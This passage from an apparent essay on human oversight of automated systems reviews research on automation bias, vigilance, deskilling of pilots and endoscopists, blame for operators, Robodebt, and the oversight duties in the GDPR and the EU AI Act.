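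The missed events resemble complacency, since students who rely on announcements may stop looking at the gauges. The wrong actions are clearer cases of automation bias, because the gauge readings contradicted the aid. But the experiment can't show whether students saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, or never looked at the gauges.

Most accounts of the experiment omit that students with the aid did better overall than students without it. Skitka didn't test the aid alone, but it would have scored 88%, because it was set up to give the right instruction for 88 of the 100 events.

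| Average number of correct responses | Students alone | Students with aid | Aid alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid got right | 71.9 | 83.0 | 88 |
| 12 events that it missed or got wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 | 0 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 | 88 |

With the aid, the students gave five more correct responses than they did alone, but less than one more than the aid would have given by itself. Although their perfect gauges gave them all the information they needed, they corrected fewer than half of the aid's errors and got about five responses wrong that the aid would have got right.

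The aid announced 94% of events, but students guessed on average that it announced only 81%, so overconfidence in the aid can't explain why they relied on it. Skitka suggested instead that people prefer to save mental effort, work less hard when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

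Experience seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
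| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions don't account for the whole gap, because right suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column. Real products are probably wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but a lower error rate could make each wrong suggestion more convincing.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound program

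Hospitals often count on doctors to notice when a program breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a program. The researchers told them that the program had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

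The researchers had edited the program's answers so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different heart recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the program they were supervising. In the other three, they were more accurate than the program but less accurate than physicians working unaided. All the program's answers in the last block were wrong, so the physicians caught 58% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 42%.

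Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the program had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline.

The decline was harder to notice than it sounds. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of recordings, and their mistakes are unrelated to the program's. They would disagree with the program on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten, 5 of the third and 8 of the last. If disagreements rose from three to five, a physician who doesn't learn the right answers could easily blame harder recordings or their own errors, but eight out of ten would be much harder to explain that way.

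Many of the physicians seem to have doubted themselves. In the group that classified each recording before seeing the program's answer, confidence in those first classifications fell but accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the program.

In the last block, physicians who classified first, a step meant to protect them from the program's influence, ended up 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the program's answer from the start. The classify-first group's initial answers were still about as accurate as before, so these physicians must have changed many right answers to wrong ones. With only 24 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result does not support the idea that deciding first helps.

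The experiment has several limitations. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. The participants worked with headphones and had no patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have influenced the results along with the program's decline. Tiredness is less likely, because the accuracy of unaided answers stayed steady. The mismatched pictures may also have confused participants in the last block.

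Real failures would probably be subtler and could follow months of good performance, which would make them harder to notice. However, a doctor with a patient in the room has evidence that these participants lacked, such as breathlessness or an earlier scan.

### Three months of supervising a learning assistant

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how supervision feels as a regular job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months at a German university, where 159 statistics students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. Students had already received the assistant's replies, so the tutors could improve only later ones.

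The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". They couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them influence the assistant, so the comments led to only one update of its instructions, in the ninth week.

The tutors also did not agree on what they were looking for. One of them noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. If nobody has decided what counts as an error, a catch rate has no definite meaning, and more attentive supervisors would not fix that.

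In the ninth week, the researchers also added new features to the tutors' review page. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for reviewers' corrections having no effect on the system's behaviour.

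Tutors who use the filter to choose the most interesting conversations will probably stay more engaged, but they no longer see a representative sample, so they could miss a fault that appears mainly in short, dull conversations.

The study covered only eight tutors, who used the new features for about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's faults they found, so it offers a plausible reason why supervisors might stop trying but no evidence that these tutors caught fewer faults as the term went on.

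### Breaks and workload limits

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. They took up about a tenth of the working time, whereas alternating half-hour shifts would need two people for every post.

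Breaks probably do less to help supervisors catch rare errors, because a rested supervisor still expects the next output to be right. They also can't prevent complacency in a supervisor who returns to three competing tasks.

The obvious remedy for complacency is to give supervisors less other work, since Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. But this removes much of the saving from automation, because supervisors can't use the time for other work, and it may make the job duller.

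The evidence for limiting how much each person watches is less consistent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who monitored three displays at once got worse almost from the first signal. In other experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources showed little or no decline over several hours, but they missed many signals throughout. Steady performance can therefore mean that a supervisor was overloaded from the start. The evidence on pace is clearer. People detect fewer signals when more events pass per minute, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. An employer who wants a higher catch rate should therefore probably limit the number of outputs per minute as well as the length of the shift.

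### Planted errors

Screeners seldom see weapons in airport baggage, so airports insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners whether they spotted them. The aim is to show screeners targets more often and to give them feedback they rarely get from real bags.

Laboratory results for this approach are mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, interrupting the normal work with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback, and that it also increased false alarms. A supervisor trained this way would probably catch more of the machine's errors but also wrongly overrule it more often, so the training is worthwhile only where missed errors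 are much more harmful than wrong overrides.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases containing cancer was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. Test cases may still be useful, since double screening is a demanding standard, but a breast screening programme that already uses two readers shouldn't expect test cases to replace one of them.

Planting enough errors also takes time. If five of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a manager would have to add about 106 planted errors to make one output in ten wrong, and supervisors would have 11% more outputs to check. Making half of the outputs wrong would take 990 planted errors, which would almost double the checking. Training may provide some of the same benefit with less work. In several studies, people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised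 with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups.

Even if planted errors don't improve supervisors' attention, they can be used to measure the catch rate in real work, which is usually unknown. If a supervisor catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that were planted, and supervisors may learn to recognise the fakes. The method also requires a safe way to remove any planted error that the supervisor misses, which is easy for a picture of a gun but not for a car's error on a public road.

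Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* supports the two other methods named in its title. False feedback seems hard to use at work, because supervisors would eventually discover that their employer was misleading them and might then ignore true feedback too.

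### Warnings, explanations and judging first

Warning people that a machine can fail does little, because a general warning doesn't show them which answers to doubt. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

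Explanations and confidence displays are meant to provide that information, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described clinicians relying too much on AI or seeking confirmation of what they already believed, and two found no change in reliance despite added explanations or closer integration into clinical work. Confidence displays also don't help if a faulty program still reports high confidence in its wrong answers. Similarly, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment saw a reassuring accuracy figure that no longer applied.

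Asking people to judge first also failed in that experiment, but the failure came when they could revise their answers. In the later blocks, a hospital that kept the first answers and ignored the program would have made fewer mistakes.

A hospital could also monitor the program by comparing its answers with physicians' first answers. Suppose again that physicians are right 80% of the time, independently of the program. The 24 physicians who judged first would together disagree with it on about 62 of 240 answers in the first block and 106 of 240 in the second. Chance would rarely move the first figure by more than about 14, so someone who compared all 24 physicians' records could have detected the fault after the second block. Each physician would have seen only one or two more disagreements than in the first block.

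## How supervisors lose the skill to step in

A supervisor who is rested, attentive and suitably skeptical of a machine may still be unable to do its job when it fails. Some supervisors have lost the skill because the machine usually does the work, which is called deskilling. Others never learned it because they started after the machine arrived.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the controls and taking over in unusual conditions. The operators lose skill because they no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. When they have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

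An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a chemical process with a few adjustments, and it moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced operator overshoots, corrects too far and sets the temperature swinging around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner again, and will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

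As automation improves, supervisors lose more of their skill at stepping in because they practice it less often. If a plant needs a person to take over once a week and five crews share the shifts, each crew gets about ten takeovers a year. If better controls reduce the plant's takeovers to one every two years, each crew gets about one a decade. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

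Part of this argument is true almost by definition, since a person who takes over only in unusual conditions will mostly face unusual conditions. The rest depends on factual claims. Bainbridge cited little evidence for one of them, that unused skills fade. Another is that routine work keeps people ready for rare emergencies, which may not be true if the two call for different skills. A third is that designers leave people the hardest cases, which also may not always be true. A well-designed deferral rule, for example, passes on only the cases that a person would handle better than the system.

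### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers turned off systems in turn, including the autopilot, the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) and the navigation computer. A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

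| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the assigned course by hand while arriving | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned altitude by hand while arriving | 5 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

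The first two rows are for flying without the autopilot or flight director, which only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. They had much more trouble working out where they were, what came next and which instrument to trust. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

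This is a problem for supervision because a person who takes over usually has to diagnose a fault before good steering can help. But the study has no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it can't show that automation caused the errors. Some pilots may never have been good at these tasks. Casner and colleagues describe older research that partly makes up for this missing evidence. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills lasted well, while memory for procedures and other thinking skills had declined significantly.

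In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, followed the radio beams to the runway less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hörmann scored how far pilots drifted from the beam. A pilot can become less precise without making a large error. Bainbridge had expected this fine control of timing and force to fade.

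### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to unassisted examinations after four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and switched it off on others.

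The researchers compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 very experienced doctors performed both sets. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

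The study was observational, and the software wasn't the only thing that changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, in ways that age and sex don't capture. Detection rates fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been partly luck.

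Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This could be because the later patients had fewer growths, or because the doctors had become less thorough generally and the software made up only some of the loss.

Lack of practice is not a convincing explanation in either case. The doctors still performed 648 unassisted procedures in the second period, only 18% fewer than before, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue, when ruling out other changes over time, that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. If the fall was real, the doctors more likely got used to letting the software look for adenomas than forgot what adenomas look like. A habit like that can change back faster than lost knowledge returns.

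### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so readers can compare figures within a row of the table but not between rows.

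| Doctors | Unassisted, before AI | With AI | Unassisted, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so the Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

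Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, is some evidence against this. It followed a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Their unassisted detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at the start kept a higher rate. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some harm caused by the software.

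The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is one worrying result with several rival explanations, and two later studies did not find the same thing. The researchers who reported that result said, in reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. The Japanese team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that the studies so far differ too much in method for definite conclusions.

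### People who never learned

The experienced doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their work before they relied on automation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Casner and colleagues similarly expect their encouraging results on hand flying to hold only if pilots first master the skill.

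A person who has lost a skill may need only a refresher, but someone who never learned it needs the original training and may not know what is missing. Testing veterans can't show whether newer supervisors ever learned the skill, so an employer could see reassuring results for years until the veterans retire.

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from a small study, and it suggests that training with AI helps their skill rather than harming it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) compared six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI from the start, across 6,000 later patients. Those trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and also spent longer looking. They may have learned from the software what subtle growths look like. But with so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could explain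 the gap, and the result reflects unaided skill only if the later examinations were done without AI.

In the Norwegian trial, AI clearly raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate while it was on. After it was turned off, their combined rate was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor performed each procedure. The software seems to have helped the doctors without teaching them much, as some AI tutors do with pupils. However, all seven had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and three of them did 25 or fewer in the final phase. The trial also had no group learning without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would otherwise have improved more.

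Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, fear that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. They want trainees to have regular sessions without the software. This seems sensible, because by the time there is firm evidence of harm, several years of trainees will have become doctors without learning to find polyps well on their own.

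### What practice costs

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators apparently wanted to do this, since managers at one automated plant had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

When a machine does a task better than a person, having the person practice on real cases leads to worse results in those cases. Suppose AI lets a doctor find growths in 8 more patients per 100, and a hospital switches it off for 100 of every 1,000 procedures. The doctors will miss growths in about 8 patients whom the AI would have helped. Suppose also that this practice fully prevents a loss of unaided skill as large as the Polish one, 6 patients per 100. If the only purpose is to prepare for days when the software breaks down, the practice is justified only if the software is unavailable for more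 than 130 of every 1,000 procedures, and few hospitals would keep software that unreliable.

The case for practice is much stronger if it also makes doctors more useful while the AI is running. If practice helped them find growths in one more patient per 100 in the 900 assisted procedures, the gain of 9 would outweigh the loss of 8. Experienced doctors like those in Norway did no better with the AI than without it, so for them practice might not lead to any more missed growths.

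However, nobody has shown that such sessions work. The Polish doctors worked without the software in nearly half their procedures, far more than any practice scheme is likely to offer, and their unassisted detection still fell. If habit caused the decline, checking how well people work unaided may matter more than how often they do it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

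Airlines face a similar trade-off when pilots practise hand flying with passengers on board. Many airlines permit some hand flying, but Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director's commands by hand keeps pilots good at reading their instruments. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their flying as reasons not to practise.

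Simulators avoid the danger and can present emergencies that a pilot may never meet in service. Bainbridge wrote that a simple simulator is enough to teach how a plant generally behaves, but that training fast and accurate reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. The results from the 747 pilots partly support this. Seven of the 16 said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults.

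Rotation gives people practice as part of their ordinary work. Haslbeck and Hörmann propose moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flying, or letting them do both. An airline would then have to keep some pilots trained on more than one type of aircraft. The proposal is plausible given how strongly recent practice predicted accuracy, but their study compared different pilots and did not follow anyone through a change of fleet. Rotation would also help pilots more with landing by hand than with diagnosing a failed instrument, because instruments rarely fail on short flights either.

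### When a skill can safely disappear

Some loss of skill is harmless. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with the calculator and argue that doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into showing the camera every part of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, impaired or misleading.

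People may not need the skill to take over a machine that can stop safely. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the obvious answer wherever it is simple and cheap. If a tractor stops in an empty field, it can wait there for a mechanic, and the farmer doesn't need to be able to plant a straight row by hand. But someone or something must keep control of an aircraft in flight, or of an industrial plant that is dangerous to shut down suddenly. If a failure develops within seconds, even a skilled person is too slow, so the automatic response has to be reliable. Bainbridge advised against building a plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

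A safe stop protects people only from detected faults. If colonoscopy software crashes, the doctor can continue unaided or book another appointment, but if it fails to mark an adenoma, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy bowel. The doctor's ability to spot growths therefore matters as long as it adds to what the software finds. Testing the software alone would show whether the doctor still adds anything.

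Even if most doctors no longer needed the skill, some would have to keep it to judge new versions of the software and audit its results. The number depends on the plan for a serious fault. If a breast screening programme plans to send every mammogram back to radiologists when its software fails, it must keep enough radiologists in practice to read them all.

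## Who answers for mistakes and what the law requires

An organisation may have a person supervise an automated system to reduce errors, or to have someone who can give reasons for a decision, hear an appeal and answer for the result. Suppose a welfare agency's software calculates 99% of payments correctly, and officers who check every payment introduce slightly more errors than they fix. The agency should drop the check if only accuracy matters, but a claimant whose payments stop still needs to know why, and may have information that the software lacks, such as that a former employer reported wages it never paid. Unlike the software, an official can listen to the claimant, correct the record and face a court or a parliamentary committee if the agency acted unlawfully.

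An official can take this kind of responsibility by reviewing only disputed cases instead of approving every output. This costs much less, and claimants who dispute a decision often supply new evidence. But the official needs to see how the software reached its result, and needs the time to investigate it and the authority to change it. An official who can only repeat the software's answer to the claimant adds neither accuracy nor accountability.

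### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who take the blame for failures over which they had limited control. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The accident began with a blocked pipe, and managers had known about problems with that pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running.

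The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was extremely high and sounded again whenever a pilot lowered it, even though lowering the nose was the correct response.

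After the Uber crash in Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

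Elish doesn't deny that the operators in these accidents made mistakes, but objects to explanations that leave out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the operators could see and do. Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish chose a few famous cases and studied public blame more than legal liability, so these cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they do show that making someone responsible for a system doesn't give that person control over it.

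### Green's argument against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

Green argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, though most research finds that they are bad at it. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled recommendations to release defendants and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

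Requiring people to supervise a flawed system they can't correct makes matters worse, because the system then looks safe enough to adopt. Green's clearest example is a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

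Green also thinks oversight policies create scapegoats. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and senior officials had chosen to use it.

Green proposes that institutions be required to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It would then test whether people can supervise the system, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would then monitor how staff used the system. Without good evidence, the agency would have to assume that supervision does not work.

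One reply is that most of this evidence concerns accuracy, so it leaves the case for reasons and appeals largely intact. Green criticises appeals mainly because they are slow and many people lack the means or knowledge to use them, which is an argument for better appeals. Another reply is that the proposal could protect bad human decisions. An agency with inconsistent or prejudiced officers could carry on without any evidence, but would need a great deal to introduce a program that might do better. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform in other ways, though the proposal does not require it to.

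Laboratory tests may also be a poor guide to real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) warn in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff may treat a hypothetical report of child abuse differently from a real one. Their study used real reports, and it is the best counterexample to Green's pessimism.

### Child-welfare staff and faulty risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the predicted risk that the child would be removed from home was above a certain level, the screen labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

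The county later found that a fault had fed wrong data, often zeros, into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake.

That gap is fairly small, but staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, since more than half of the underrated reports they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

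Staff could still see the original records, which were often correct where the program's data were wrong, and they had learned the job before they began using the program. Newer staff might not do as well. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a recalculated score is still only a prediction, so the study can't show how many decisions were correct.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a later study of the same program, found that staff reduced racial disparities in the program's decisions. Most said they had not set out to do so but had considered each family's whole situation, whereas the program counted old records against parents.

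A program can also be useless if staff rely on their own judgement. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in a Colorado county, where staff discussed each report before looking at its score. They found only two decisions across 207 reports that changed because of a score. Staff accepted scores that matched their views and explained away the rest. Staff who use scores this way would resist faulty ones but also get little benefit from good ones.

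### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes people who had real power to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) describes how, before 2015, the welfare department compared what people on benefits had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply details. By late 2016, Robodebt was sending 20,000 letters a week.

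If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system spread their income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The tax office has a record of $13,000. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights at $500 each, so the person appears to have hidden $6,500 while on benefits.

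Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging their income was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The social policy department's own lawyers had warned it in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. By January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. According to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The government then reduced the averaged debts to zero.

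People could object, but the design made this difficult. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to addresses that were years out of date, so the intended recipients may not have known there was a decision to appeal.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But adding an approver alone would not have solved the problem. In a manual version in 2015, officers raised debts from the same tax data when people did not respond. Before then, officers had protected people because their job was to find out what someone had really earned. Robodebt therefore supports both human investigation and Green's view that senior officials must justify a system before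 anyone on the front line has to run it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to seek review, explaining plainly how automated decisions work, and publishing the rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. UTS (2023) reports that the government accepted the proposals for a legal framework and an auditing body.

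### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article's protections apply whether or not a human reviewer would be more accurate.

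The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation could have a clerk approve every result. European data protection authorities have said such token involvement doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency said it had decided nothing. Under the judgment, the score's influence on the decision matters more than who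 signs the refusal, but the court didn't specify how strong that influence must be.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

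Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's experiment suggests that this is a weak safeguard if it leads only to a warning.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 therefore has no enforcement record yet. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

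### Evidence that supervision works in practice

An organisation could use a training certificate, a job description and a stop button to show an inspector that someone is in a position to intervene, but not that the person catches mistakes. California's rule that a tractor must have an operator at the controls has the same limitation. Wilson and colleagues point out that the law can even reward empty claims of human involvement. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that their systems qualified.

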